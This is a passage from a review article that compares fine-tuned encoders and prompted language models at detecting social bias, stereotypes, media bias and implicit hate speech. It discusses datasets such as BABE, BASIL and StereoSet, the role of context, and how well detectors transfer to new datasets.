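| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.95 |

Fine-tuning added 37 to 54 points to each model's best prompted score. RoBERTa-large, which is far smaller, reached 0.91. The prompted models confused anti-stereotypes with stereotypes and neutral sentences, and Mistral-7B hardly ever identified an anti-stereotype without examples in the prompt.

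Not all of this gain shows better judgement of stereotypes. Fine-tuned Gemma scored about 0.90 on both stereotypes and anti-stereotypes, so its average on the remaining three classes must have been close to 0.98. Those classes differ in source and style. The neutral facts read like an encyclopedia, and the "bias" class reuses sentences from StereoSet, including ones that contradict a stereotype. A fine-tuned model can learn to recognise the source. Even on stereotypes alone, though, Gemma's score rose from at most 0.57 to 0.90.

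Tomar and colleagues also tested small models with both prompting and fine-tuning, using StereoSet for stereotypes and ToxicBias, a set of online comments, for bias. They gave the prompted models five labelled examples.

| Model | Bias, prompted | Bias, fine-tuned | Stereotypes, prompted | Stereotypes, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
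| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The Llama rows compare slightly different models, because Tomar and colleagues prompted Llama 3 and fine-tuned Llama 3.1. The gains from training are much smaller for the ToxicBias comments than for StereoSet's crowd-written sentences. One reason may be that the ToxicBias annotators labeled comments inconsistently, which would limit what a model can learn even from thousands of examples. For instance, one of the examples in the prompt is a comment that Alaska has "some ugly women", which the dataset labels as unbiased.

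The prompts were also minimal. They asked whether a sentence was biased without defining bias, and the program compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. Tomar and colleagues picked the best of six wordings on validation data, but the wordings differed only in phrases such as "contains a bias" and "biased or not". Their results show that fine-tuning beats a weak baseline, a bare question with a few examples.

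### Job advertisements and news

Bias in a job advertisement often lies in requirements that sound harmless, such as a request for "digital natives", which discourages older applicants without mentioning age. A master's project, MSc Practicum Everitt-Ryan 2024, compared fine-tuning and prompting on such texts, with seven kinds of bias and a neutral category. The best detector was a fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with about 3 billion weights, which beat GPT-4o with a zero-shot prompt. The project also tested smaller models with labelled examples and chain-of-thought prompts, but it didn't try either with GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-4o could have done.

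Everitt and Ryan's *Model Card for flan-t5-xl-job-bias-seq2seq-cls* gives detailed scores for a closely related version of the winner, which they trained without QLoRA. Its macro-F1 was 0.74. Among the kinds of bias, it did best on feminine-coded language, at 0.92, and worst on disability, at 0.61, where it missed over half the cases. Only 37% of the advertisements it labelled neutral were actually neutral, on a test set with 80 cases in every category. An employer who relied on it to clear advertisements would therefore let many biased ones through. Some of the benchmark's text is synthetic, judging by its name, so results on real advertisements may differ.

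News is the only area here where a prompted model matched the fine-tuned ones. In *Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization*, Menzner and Leidner (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a prompt that defined 27 types of news bias, from loaded word choice to whataboutism, with two example sentences for each. They also fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 on about 100 short articles assembled from BABE or BASIL, and gave these copies the same prompt.

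The error rates and balanced accuracy below come from the counts that Menzner and Leidner publish.

| Test data | Detector | F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BABE | GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.58 | 28% | 47% | 0.62 |
| BABE | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on BABE | 0.76 | 29% | 21% | 0.75 |
| BABE | GPT-4, prompted | 0.66 | 9% | 46% | 0.72 |
| BASIL | GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.33 | 20% | 64% | 0.58 |
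| BASIL | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on BASIL | 0.39 | 32% | 44% | 0.62 |
| BASIL | GPT-4, prompted | 0.44 | 15% | 56% | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning clearly improved GPT-3.5. Whether the fine-tuned model beat GPT-4 depends on the dataset and the metric. It led by 10 points of F1 on BABE but by only 3 points of balanced accuracy, and the 3-point lead could be due to chance. GPT-4 was slightly ahead on BASIL.

Here F1 instead understates how well GPT-4 did. GPT-4 separated biased from unbiased sentences in the BABE test set fairly well, but it flagged few sentences as biased and scored 0.66. Flagging every sentence would score the same, because about half of them are biased. GPT-4's false positive rate was 9%, compared with 56% for Llama-3.1-70B on social bias. This low rate is consistent with the low bias ratings that newer models gave news articles in Wessel and colleagues' study.

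Menzner and Leidner also labelled 133 biased sentences by type, from a set of 27 types. GPT-4 named the right type for 45% of them, compared with 41% for a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned on BABE, BASIL and synthetic articles, and under 5% for guessing. Neither BABE nor BASIL has labels for these types, so the fine-tuned model was trained on type labels from GPT-4 and had little chance of outperforming it.

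GPT-3.5 was also not strong for a fine-tuned model. Ordinary RoBERTa models reach about 0.85 on BABE, so GPT-4 would have scored far below a well-trained encoder there.

### The advantage of testing on familiar material

Each of these studies trained and tested its fine-tuned models on data from the same sources. Majumdar and colleagues' encoders were trained on over 20,000 labelled texts from the same twelve datasets used for testing. They could learn each dataset's writing style, the groups it covered and its dividing line between biased and unbiased text. A prompted model learns little of this from ten examples.

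Fine-tuning lets a model learn a dataset's local conventions, and whether that makes the comparison with prompting unfair depends on how a team plans to use the detector. If the team has labelled a few thousand of its own posts and will run the detector on more of the same, learning those conventions is the purpose of training. The test then measures the performance the team will get, at least until the posts change. If the team downloads a detector that someone else trained, the published score may be a very poor guide to how it will perform on the team's own posts.

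Shejole and Bhattacharyya tested two existing stereotype detectors on StereoDetect. The detectors had macro-F1 scores of 0.44 and 0.63, about the same as the prompted models, while the model fine-tuned on StereoDetect had 0.95. The detectors' low scores partly reflect a mismatch in definitions, because the older datasets they were trained on don't separate stereotypes from biased judgements of individuals. But a team that downloads an existing detector faces the same mismatch.

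Two studies from 2026 reduce the advantage that encoders get from familiar test data by testing them on outside data. *PersonaHate* (2026) trained encoders on synthetic hate speech, then tested them on four other benchmarks. DeBERTa-v3, with 184 million weights, averaged an F1 of 77.5, 1.1 points below Claude Opus 4.6. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, did better than both at 81.1. DeBERTa-v3 no longer had the large lead that encoders have on familiar data, but its score is impressive for such a small model trained without any human-written hate speech. These benchmarks cover hate speech in general, so the result may not hold for implied bias.

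*SarcasTraps* (2026) tested sarcasm in Turkish, where a hostile message can look like praise. Encoders fine-tuned on other Turkish hate speech data had an F1 of 0.74 to 0.83 on posts without sarcasm. They missed many of the hateful sarcastic posts, and in most of these cases all five training runs of the same encoder made the same mistake, so retraining didn't help much. The two prompted models caught more of the hate, but at least one of them flagged 77 of the 107 harmless sarcastic posts, often because the posts criticised politicians. Neither method had a clear advantage on this kind of implicit hate, so a team would have to decide whether it could better tolerate missed hate or false flags.

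Tonneau and colleagues also used only tweets that none of the detectors had trained on, and tested GPT-5.1 alongside the five most downloaded hate speech classifiers for each language. However, they measured how well the classifiers ranked tweets but measured precision and recall for GPT-5.1, so their results don't directly show which method performs better.

### What models from 2026 change

The prompted models in the main comparisons date mostly from 2024, and most are small by current standards. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try chain-of-thought prompting. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) found that written-out reasoning helped small models more on subjective tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, than on objective ones, where it often made no difference or lowered performance. A prompt that forbids explanation may therefore make models worse at detecting implied bias in particular.

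*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) comes closest to retesting fine-tuning against prompting. It replaced the classifiers from 24 recent papers with typed decision models, a new kind of prompted model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of a written reply. It kept each paper's test data and metric. The main model was TypeSafe's Jev, and the others included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions.

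Without any labels, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets. In most of those 12 cases, the original method hadn't trained on the task's human labels. On the 38 test sets where it had, Jev matched it on only 4.

HateXplain, one of two hate speech test sets, labels posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Jev had a macro-F1 of 55.6 on it, compared with 64.0 for the original paper's method and 56.0 for the language model that paper prompted. In Majumdar and colleagues' version of HateXplain, which merges hateful and offensive posts, prompting and fine-tuning tied. The difference suggests that prompted models can distinguish abusive posts from normal ones but don't separate hateful from offensive posts the way these annotators did.

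In the other test set, the task is to identify the type of implicit hate. Its annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote white supremacy or praise hate groups, even if they don't call for violence. Jev took the name literally and applied it to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls mainly to unstated conventions like this, which even a more capable model can't infer from a label's name. GPT-6 Luna Decisions and the two other rival models also fell short of the original method on every such test set they were run on.

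When Šuppa and Kopčan added sentences to the prompt that spelled out the annotators' conventions, scores rose by only 2.5 points on average. Fully optimised questions, whose answers fed a small trained classifier, added 14.4 points. Some of what annotators do seems hard to explain in a sentence or two.

Frontier chat models show a similar gap in detecting propaganda, which overlaps with biased news. In *ProBel* (2026), with reasoning, GPT-5 scored a macro-F1 of 0.66 on English texts and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.67, compared with 0.74 for a fine-tuned model. The older and much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.68 with a zero-shot prompt, so greater general ability brought no gain on this task. On Arabic texts, the fine-tuned model led GPT-5 by 12 points and Gemini by 26.

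Fine-tuned models did better than prompted ones on two related tasks. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared them with zero-shot models at classifying Reddit replies to misinformation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.42, below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.50, although clearer labels narrowed such differences. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) sorted 2,000 political events, and the best commercial model was right 66% of the time, compared with 73% for the weakest fine-tuned one. Examples, reasoning or retrieval would probably have improved the prompted models, according to the paper.

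That caveat applies to most of this evidence. None of these 2026 studies compared a well-trained encoder with a frontier model given a full definition, retrieved examples and room to reason, while reporting both error rates on implied bias. *BAIT* found that ten examples greatly improved current models on a related task, so zero-shot results probably understate what they can do. The outdated-model objection is therefore unresolved for the best prompts, but newer models with simple prompts haven't closed the gap.

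The fine-tuned models in the older comparisons are also out of date. RoBERTa is from 2019, and Majumdar and colleagues fine-tuned no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters. Šuppa and Kopčan gave several methods the same 500 training labels, plus a validation set, on 13 tasks from various fields. They measured how much of the gap between zero-shot Jev and the original method each one closed. Fine-tuned encoders closed a median of 59%, and Jev with calibrated probabilities and optimised questions closed 72%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026, with LoRA closed 97%. With a few hundred labels, a well-optimised prompt could compete with a small fine-tuned encoder, but fine-tuning a large recent model worked better than either.

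## Bias that depends on context outside the sentence

Most of the detectors compared so far received one sentence or one post at a time. That can be enough to judge the surveyor sentence, but even a more capable model can't judge the aside about the brother in the library article without the rest of the story.

### Three kinds of missing context

Suppose a hospital uses a detector to screen its records for stigmatising language, meaning wording that could make the next doctor think less of a patient. In the note "Patient claims she took her tablets," the verb "claims" suggests that she may be lying. But the doubt has a clinical basis if the line above reports a blood test that found no trace of the drug, so the surrounding text matters.

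Whether a sentence is biased also depends on the situation, including who is speaking, to whom, and whether the writer endorses the words or only quotes them. A doctor who copies "drug seeker" from another clinic's letter in order to dispute it isn't insulting the patient. Detecting bias in other notes requires background knowledge. Hospital staff sometimes call a patient who keeps coming back a "frequent flyer", and a detector that doesn't recognize the slang will mistake it for a remark about travel and not flag it.

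News and social media posts have the same gaps, and engineers fill them differently for the two kinds of detector.

| Missing context | Example | Trained classifier | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding text | Whether other outlets reported the same detail | A longer input, or an extra layer that combines the vectors of many sentences | The article, thread or rival reports, pasted into the prompt |
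| Situation | Whether a comment repeats an insult or objects to it | Fields for the speaker and the audience, present in training and in use | A line in the prompt that states who wrote the text and for whom |
| Background knowledge | That a harmless-looking phrase is code for a group | Labelled examples containing the phrase, or looked-up facts added to the input | What the model learned earlier, or a glossary in the prompt |

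A trained classifier usually needs the context during training too, so its dataset must include that context and labels from annotators who took it into account. Few datasets meet both requirements. According to *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* (2024), BASIL and a smaller collection called BiasedSents were the only two whose annotators labelled sentences for media bias with the article in view. BABE's annotators judged each sentence separately, so a classifier trained on BABE with the articles attached would still learn to reproduce judgements made without them.

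A prompted model needs no such dataset, because an engineer can paste the article into the prompt. But defining context-dependent bias in the prompt doesn't replace the context itself. *Experiments in News Bias Detection with Pre-Trained Neural Transformers* (2024) used a prompt that defined nine kinds of bias. Another version of the prompt left out three of the definitions, including both kinds of context bias, because the dataset didn't include the context they depend on.

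### One event, different facts

BASIL contains three reports of Mike Huckabee's announcement that he was running for president. The Huffington Post added that he had been the longest-serving governor of Arkansas. The New York Times added that he opposed same-sex marriage and had recently suggested that homosexuality was a lifestyle choice like drinking or swearing. BASIL's annotators marked both sentences as informational bias.

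Both sentences are plainly worded, but readers of one article learn that the candidate is experienced, while readers of the other learn something that would put many people off. Van den Berg and Markert (2020) use this example in *Context in Informational Bias Detection* and point out that even the direction of the bias depends on the article. The candidate's long service could count against him in an article about older Republican candidates who have lost touch with a more progressive generation. One could also object that a candidate's record and opinions belong in any report of his candidacy. Such disputes help explain why BASIL's annotators agreed so little before they discussed their markings.

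A detector that receives only the sentence about his years as governor has to give the same answer wherever the sentence appears. Suppose it appears in ten articles and is biased in six of them. The best such a detector can do is to flag it every time and be wrong in four. Li, Yan and Dong (2026), in *HierBias*, state the general point as an inequality:

H(y | s, C) ≤ H(y | s)

Here y is the label, s is the sentence, C is the rest of the article, and H is entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains about the label. Knowing the context can lower this uncertainty but never raise it. The inequality describes an ideal detector, but a real one trained on a few thousand sentences may do worse with more input.

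Trained classifiers also tend to rely on features these sentences lack. Wessel and Horych (2024) examined which words influenced the output of media bias classifiers and found that the classifiers focused too much on rare, strongly charged words.

### Why the input limit matters

Fahs and colleagues gave their classifiers one sentence at a time, with a limit of 128 tokens, or about three average sentences in BASIL. They acknowledge that this setup can't capture framing or omission. Fan and colleagues also gave their model, BERT, single sentences. BERT accepts up to 512 tokens, and the articles in BASIL average about 750 words, so most of them wouldn't fit.

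Cutting each article off at the limit would be a poor solution because informational bias in BASIL is spread evenly throughout the article. Lexical bias is concentrated in the first quarter, where reporters try to hook the reader, but informational bias is more common, making up 72% of the marked passages.

Even an encoder that could read the whole article would lack the other outlets' reports, which BASIL's annotators used to settle doubtful cases. The three reports of an event total about 2,200 words. Omission is even harder to detect for any system that labels sentences. The Huffington Post article, for example, leaves out Huckabee's views on marriage, but it contains no sentence that such a system could flag for the omission.

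Fan and colleagues tried one crude way of using the article that required no training. A word-counting formula picked the four sentences in each article that seemed least like the rest, on the theory that a writer has to go off topic to bring in slanted background. These picks had an F1 of 0.26 for informational bias, compared with 0.43 for fine-tuned BERT. Four random sentences per article would get about 0.15, so how well a sentence fits its article gives some indication of bias.

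### Adding articles to a trained detector

Van den Berg and Markert ran the clearest test of how context affects bias detection. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect informational bias in single sentences from BASIL, then built versions that also received neighbouring sentences, the full article, or all three outlets' articles on the same event.

The article versions get around the input limit by working in two stages. RoBERTa first turns every sentence into a vector. A second, smaller network then processes an article's vectors in order and condenses them into one summary vector. The classifier receives the vector of the sentence being classified, together with the summary of one article or of all three.

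The table shows averages over five training runs. The false positive rates can be calculated from the other figures and the number of biased sentences, 1,221 out of 7,977.

| Input | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone | 43.1 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 9.8% |
| With neighbouring sentences, best version | 42.3 | 36.9 | 38.7 | 9.1% |
| With the full article | 38.8 | 47.8 | 42.8 | 13.6% |
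| With all three outlets' articles | 39.7 | 49.6 | 44.1 | 13.6% |

Only the three-article version was significantly better than the sentence alone, and by just 2 points of F1. It caught about 100 more biased sentences but raised about 250 more false alarms. Some of the extra detections could come from flagging more sentences overall. The last two rows have the same false positive rate, so they are easier to interpret. Adding the other outlets' reports increased recall by about 2 points, or about 22 sentences.

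Adding the neighbouring sentences made the detector worse. Van den Berg and Markert attribute this to a shortage of data. This version labelled several sentences at once, and grouping them left only about 1,650 training sequences, or 860 with longer groups. The neighbours may well contain useful information, as the inequality above allows, but the model had too few examples to learn how to use it.

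Almost half of BASIL's informational bias is inside quotations, where a reporter lets someone else voice an opinion, and a detector can find much of it by using the quotation marks as a cue. The sentence-only model caught 55% of the biased sentences with bias in a quote but only 28% of the others. With all three articles, these figures rose to 61% and 39%, so detection improved more outside quotations, roughly as one would expect. The improvement was also larger for long sentences than for short ones.

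The way researchers split the data affected scores much more than context did. When van den Berg and Markert let sentences from the same article appear in both the training and test sets, the sentence-only model scored 49.9, nearly 8 points higher than when they kept all reports of an event in the same set. This difference is about four times the gain from adding other outlets' articles. A model can learn the target of an article's slant from the training sentences and recognise the same material in the test set. Fan and colleagues' BERT score of 0.43 comes from the easier kind of split.

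Later systems tried to add context more selectively. *Modeling Multi-level Context for Informational Bias Detection by Contrastive Learning* (2022) builds a graph that links sentences with similar meanings or with relations such as explanation or contrast. The detector then combines information along these links instead of treating the article as one long sequence. The paper reports a large improvement over earlier systems on BASIL. *Target-Aware Contextual Political Bias Detection in News* (2023) considers the person or party that a sentence might be biased against. BASIL records this target for every marked passage.

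HierBias is a recent detector that uses other sentences as context. RoBERTa encodes each sentence, and a small transformer network then updates each sentence's vector using the others. Li and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.853 on BABE with the transformer network and 0.831 without it. The benefit levelled off at about eight sentences of context.

There are good reasons to doubt that this gain comes from understanding context. BABE's records include each sentence's source article, so Li and colleagues could have retrieved the surrounding text, but they don't say whether they did. BABE's annotators didn't consider that text, so it can't have affected their labels. Neighbouring sentences might still help by showing that an article comes from a slanted outlet, where sentences are more likely to be biased. The test set also has only about 370 sentences, so the standard error of each score is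 nearly as large as the gain.

### Giving a prompted model the whole text

The first large chat models were not good at detecting slant across a whole text, even when the input contained all the information they needed. In *Intertwined Biases Across Social Media Spheres*, Liu, Li and Wang (2024) wanted to label YouTube comments and Reddit posts for six kinds of bias. They compared GPT-3.5 with five small models fine-tuned on existing bias datasets, using 100 hand-labelled posts from each of five areas such as politics and sports.

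Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did well on linguistic bias, which lies in word choice. It struggled with what they call text-level context bias, where a post's words and statements together build a one-sided account of an event. They used ConvBERT, a fine-tuned encoder, for that category. Giving GPT-3.5 one or three examples made little difference.

The scores behind this choice are hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues report a weighted F1, which weights each class by its size, and fewer than 20% of their labels were positive. A detector that flags nothing would get a weighted F1 of 0.71 if 20% of posts were biased, and 0.85 if 10% were. ConvBERT's scores for text-level context bias ranged from 0.56 in politics to 0.87 in entertainment.

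Liu and colleagues deliberately kept to bias that shows in the post itself, so this category also isn't context-dependent bias in the sense used here, despite its name. They excluded replies to other comments, as well as categories that depend on the reader's beliefs or on which events a platform chooses to present. They found that a 2023 model was better at judging words than at judging how a short text fits together.

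Haider and colleagues gave GPT-4o much more context in the Media Bias Detector. Even when the system labels single sentences, the prompt contains the entire article as a numbered list, because a sentence's tone can depend on what comes before it. Another prompt tells GPT-4o to extract every direct quotation and look for the speaker's name, occupation and affiliation in the article. Researchers can then check whether a newspaper quotes one party's politicians more often than the other's.

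To compare outlets, the system automates part of what BASIL's annotators did by hand:

1. It converts the day's articles into vectors and groups those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, which usually means that they cover the same event. GPT-4o then checks the headlines and corrects the groups.
2. Within each event, it keeps the sentences that GPT-4o has labelled as statements of fact.
3. It groups these sentences by similarity too, with a threshold of 0.8, so that different wordings of one fact end up together.
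4. A smaller model summarises each group in one sentence, and researchers can look up which outlets included that fact.

Applied to the Huckabee reports, this method could show that only one outlet mentioned his years as governor, but not whether the other outlets were wrong to leave them out. Haider and colleagues decline to score articles for bias, because a score would require an unbiased version of the article for comparison. They also acknowledge that the system can't detect false balance, where an article gives equal weight to claims that don't deserve it.

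GPT-4o's ratings of political lean, from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican, correlated with those of three doctoral students at 0.80 on average, about as well as the students' ratings correlated with each other (0.76). But the test used only 50 articles, which Haider and colleagues had chosen to cover the full range of lean and tone evenly. Raters agree more easily on such a set than on ordinary news, where most articles are near the middle. The grouping of articles by event also matched human judgement closely, with an F1 of 0.92, but Haider and colleagues did not validate the grouping of facts. That step matters most for finding omissions, and it could fail if two reporters describe the same fact in very different words.

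Haider and colleagues don't rate the political lean of single sentences because they found such ratings unreliable. Given the full article in the prompt, GPT-4o could judge its overall lean but apparently couldn't reliably identify which sentences were responsible. Article-level ratings could help a newsroom check whether its coverage is drifting, but they would be less useful to an editor who wants slanted passages marked for correction, which is the task BASIL sets. Newer models may do better.

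Neither study tested the same model with and without the surrounding text, so they don't show how much the context contributed. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Maab and colleagues as evidence that document-level context consistently improves detection across several families of models. Adding context also makes prompts longer and more expensive, which is one reason to send a large model only the texts that need it.

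Comparing outlets can't reveal a fact that all of them left out. *NewsLens* (2026) describes a system that uses prompted models to present a story in a progressive and a conservative framing, then lists what both leave out. For a group of articles about Kashmir, the list consistently included independent verification of the casualty figures and the prospects for a long-term diplomatic settlement. Such a list depends on the model's background knowledge of what a full report would contain. An editor would have to check each item. For example, reporters may have left out the verification because nobody had done it yet.

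### Background knowledge and BiasAlert

Looking up known stereotypes is another way to give a detector background knowledge. *BiasAlert* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for text written by chatbots, using a database built from biased posts in SBIC that pairs groups with biased descriptions of them. For each new text, the system retrieves the most similar entries and adds them to the prompt. The model is instructed to identify the group and the description first, then judge the text against the retrieved entries.

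Fan, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model, Llama-2-7B, on instructions built from RedditBias. They added the parts one at a time and gave GPT-4 the same aids without fine-tuning it. The table shows accuracy on the held-out 30% of RedditBias.

| Setup | Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no aids | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Prompted, step-by-step instructions | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Prompted, instructions and retrieval | 0.59 | 0.67 |
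| Prompted, instructions, retrieval and examples | – | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned, instructions | 0.74 | – |
| Fine-tuned, instructions and retrieval | 0.83 | – |
| Fine-tuned, instructions, retrieval and examples | 0.84 | – |

Llama-2's starting accuracy of 0.43 overstates how well it detected bias. Its F1 without any aids was 0.03, so it flagged almost nothing, and its accuracy was about equal to the share of comments that are unbiased.

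Retrieval raised Llama-2's accuracy by 8 points before fine-tuning and 9 points after it, so the database contributed something that training on RedditBias did not. Retrieval raised GPT-4's accuracy by 5 points. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2's accuracy much more, by 23 points without retrieval and 24 with it. Examples in the prompt added only 1 or 2 points.

Llama-2 probably gained most from learning what RedditBias's annotators count as biased. Fan, Chen and colleagues instead conclude that language models don't know enough about human social bias to detect it without outside help. But in their own results, fine-tuned Llama-2 without the database reached 0.74, ahead of GPT-4 with every aid, though GPT-4 almost certainly knows more stereotypes than a model with 7 billion weights. The training and test comments also came from the same collection, so the same stereotypes could appear in both.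 On CrowS-Pairs, which the detector had not trained on, its accuracy was 0.70, below the 0.76 of OpenAI's moderation tool.

The aids helped GPT-4 more with describing bias than with detecting it. Its detection accuracy rose by only 8 points, but the share of answers that got the verdict, type of bias, targeted group and description all right rose from 21% to 56%. That improvement alone might make retrieval worthwhile for an auditor who needs to know whom a text targets.

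Fan, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that BiasAlert's retriever can't connect an implied expression of bias with the matching entry in the database. For the surveyor sentence, it might return entries about women's jobs, or about men. An entry stating that women are bad at maths would be more useful, but it has little in common with the sentence until the implication is spelled out. BiasAlert searches with the original text, but a detector could write out the implied claim first and search for that. BiasAlert also doesn't check whether the retrieved entries are relevant before passing them to the model, so a failed search can add distracting material to the prompt.

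## How detectors fare on new sources, definitions and languages

Most comparisons of fine-tuning with prompting leave out cross-dataset tests, which score a detector on a dataset it wasn't trained on, as BiasAlert's test on CrowS-Pairs did. These tests matter to teams that download a finished detector, and to teams that train their own and later add a new source or language. A fine-tuned model can lose more accuracy from such a change, because some of what it learned may hold only for its training data. A prompted model given only a definition hasn't adapted to any one dataset, though it can still do worse on harder material.

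### From BABE to BASIL

Fahs and colleagues fine-tuned four encoders on BABE, then tested them on BABE's held-out sentences and on BASIL without further training. They also ran four zero-shot models on both datasets. The table gives macro-F1.

| Model | Fine-tuned, BABE | Fine-tuned, BASIL | Zero-shot, BABE | Zero-shot, BASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| DistilBERT | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
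| BERT | 0.78 | 0.61 | – | – |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| BART | – | – | 0.49 | 0.24 |

Fahs and colleagues tested three models both fine-tuned and zero-shot. On BABE, the fine-tuned versions scored 22 to 28 points higher. On BASIL, the fine-tuned versions scored 15 to 21 points lower than they had on BABE. RoBERTa's lead over its zero-shot counterpart narrowed from 22 points to 16 and DeBERTa's from 25 to 7, while DistilBERT's grew from 28 to 30. All results come from one split and one training run, so a change of a point or two is not meaningful.

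These leads are over a weak baseline. The zero-shot models only judged whether a news sentence gave more support to "This example is biased" or to "This example is not biased". Fahs and colleagues suggest that this fails because a loaded word rarely changes what a sentence asserts. "The mayor caved in" and "the mayor agreed" report much the same event, so neither gives the model much reason to infer bias. Fahs and colleagues tried only that one wording and didn't test any instruction-following models. On BASIL, a coin flip would score about 0.45 and a detector that flags everything would score 0.17. BART scored 0.24, so it probably called most sentences biased.

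GPT-4 given a page of definitions is a fairer comparison for fine-tuned RoBERTa. The error rates Menzner and Leidner published for it imply a macro-F1 of about 0.72 on BABE and 0.65 on BASIL. Against these scores, RoBERTa's lead shrinks from 13 points to 5. The two studies used different test sentences, however. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and a current one might well close the remaining gap.

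GPT-4 was trained on neither dataset and still lost 7 points, which suggests that BASIL is harder. Fahs and colleagues warn against attributing the fine-tuned models' larger losses to the new articles alone, because the datasets differ in three ways. BASIL's articles cover other events and topics. Its annotators marked informational bias as well as slanted wording. They also marked passages rather than sentences, so Fahs and colleagues had to count a sentence as biased if it contained any marked passage, which may have added errors to the labels.

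The difference in definition is probably large. Spinde and colleagues count 448 BASIL sentences with lexical bias, the kind that BABE covers, while *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* counts 1,623 with lexical or informational bias. A detector that flagged exactly those 448 would have a macro-F1 of 0.67 against the broader labels. RoBERTa scored 0.70, so it must have detected some informational bias too. It may have responded to loaded words in quotations, since 42% of the passages that Fan and colleagues' annotators marked are inside quotes.

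The datasets also differ in the prevalence of biased sentences, which is about 50% in BABE and 20% in BASIL. A detector that correctly labels 85% of biased sentences and 85% of unbiased ones in both datasets would have a macro-F1 of 0.85 on BABE and 0.80 on BASIL. Prevalence could therefore account for about 5 of the 15 points that fine-tuned RoBERTa lost. By the same calculation, it could account for 6 of the 9 points that zero-shot RoBERTa lost, which leaves the fine-tuned model with the larger unexplained drop.

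Fahs and colleagues didn't train a model on BASIL itself, which would have shown how much of that drop comes from the change of dataset. The RoBERTa model that van den Berg and Markert trained on single BASIL sentences gives a rough idea. Its macro-F1 works out at about 0.66, though its task, finding informational bias alone, was harder. A detector trained on BABE may therefore do about as well on BASIL as a single-sentence detector can.

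### Why a better starting model helps most on new data

Cheremetiev and colleagues provide the missing comparison for implicit hate. They fine-tuned models on the Implicit Hate Corpus and tested them on three other datasets, and also trained models on each of those three. In the table, LAHN is an earlier method that trains RoBERTa to distinguish similar posts with opposite labels. All scores are macro-F1.

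| Model | Implicit Hate Corpus | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAHN | 80.6 | 64.0 | 49.5 | 64.5 |
| Llama3-8B, fine-tuned | 78.4 | 60.1 | 54.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 77.0 | 64.0 | 56.7 | 71.4 |
| NV-Embed, only the classifier trained | 79.8 | 72.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| NV-Embed, fine-tuned | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |
| NV-Embed, fine-tuned on the dataset in the column | 81.2 | 87.0 | 90.4 | 86.7 |

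On the Implicit Hate Corpus, the best embedding model, Jasper, beat LAHN by only 1.1 points. On ToxiGen, NV-Embed beat LAHN by 20.35 points. ToxiGen gives the most favourable comparison, since other earlier methods had done better than LAHN on SBIC and DynaHate, and NV-Embed beat the best of them by 9 to 10 points. Even these smaller gains on new data were many times the gain on familiar data.

A likely reason is that training on a dataset makes up for a weaker starting model when the test data come from the same dataset. RoBERTa can learn which phrases and topics the annotators of the Implicit Hate Corpus tended to label as hate, which brings its performance close to the limit set by inconsistent labels. Many of those phrases are missing from ToxiGen, so the classifier has to rely on whether a new statement's vector is close to those of training posts with a similar meaning. That depends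 heavily on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

The results for NV-Embed with frozen weights support this explanation. Training only a classifier on its vectors beat LAHN by 12 points on ToxiGen, more than half of the full 20-point gain. Fine-tuning the model on hate speech added the other 8 points, which shows that fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model narrower. Size alone isn't enough, however, because Llama3-8B did no better than LAHN on ToxiGen. Its score also varied more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6 points compared with 0.4 for NV-Embed, so testing a single run on new data could be badly misleading.

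Training NV-Embed on the Implicit Hate Corpus instead of the dataset it was tested on lowered its score by 2 points on ToxiGen, 10 on SBIC and 18 on DynaHate (last row of the table). DynaHate's annotators wrote many of its posts to fool a detector. For SBIC, Cheremetiev and colleagues counted offensive posts as hate, so the definition changed as well as the source.

How well a detector transfers also depends on which dataset it was trained on. With frozen NV-Embed vectors, a classifier trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus scored 73 on SBIC, while one trained on SBIC scored 64 on the Implicit Hate Corpus. Cheremetiev and colleagues consider the Implicit Hate Corpus the better training set for general use. They didn't test a prompted model, so their results don't show whether a fine-tuned detector that transfers well would beat a good prompt on the same posts.

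### General experiments on fine-tuning and in-context learning

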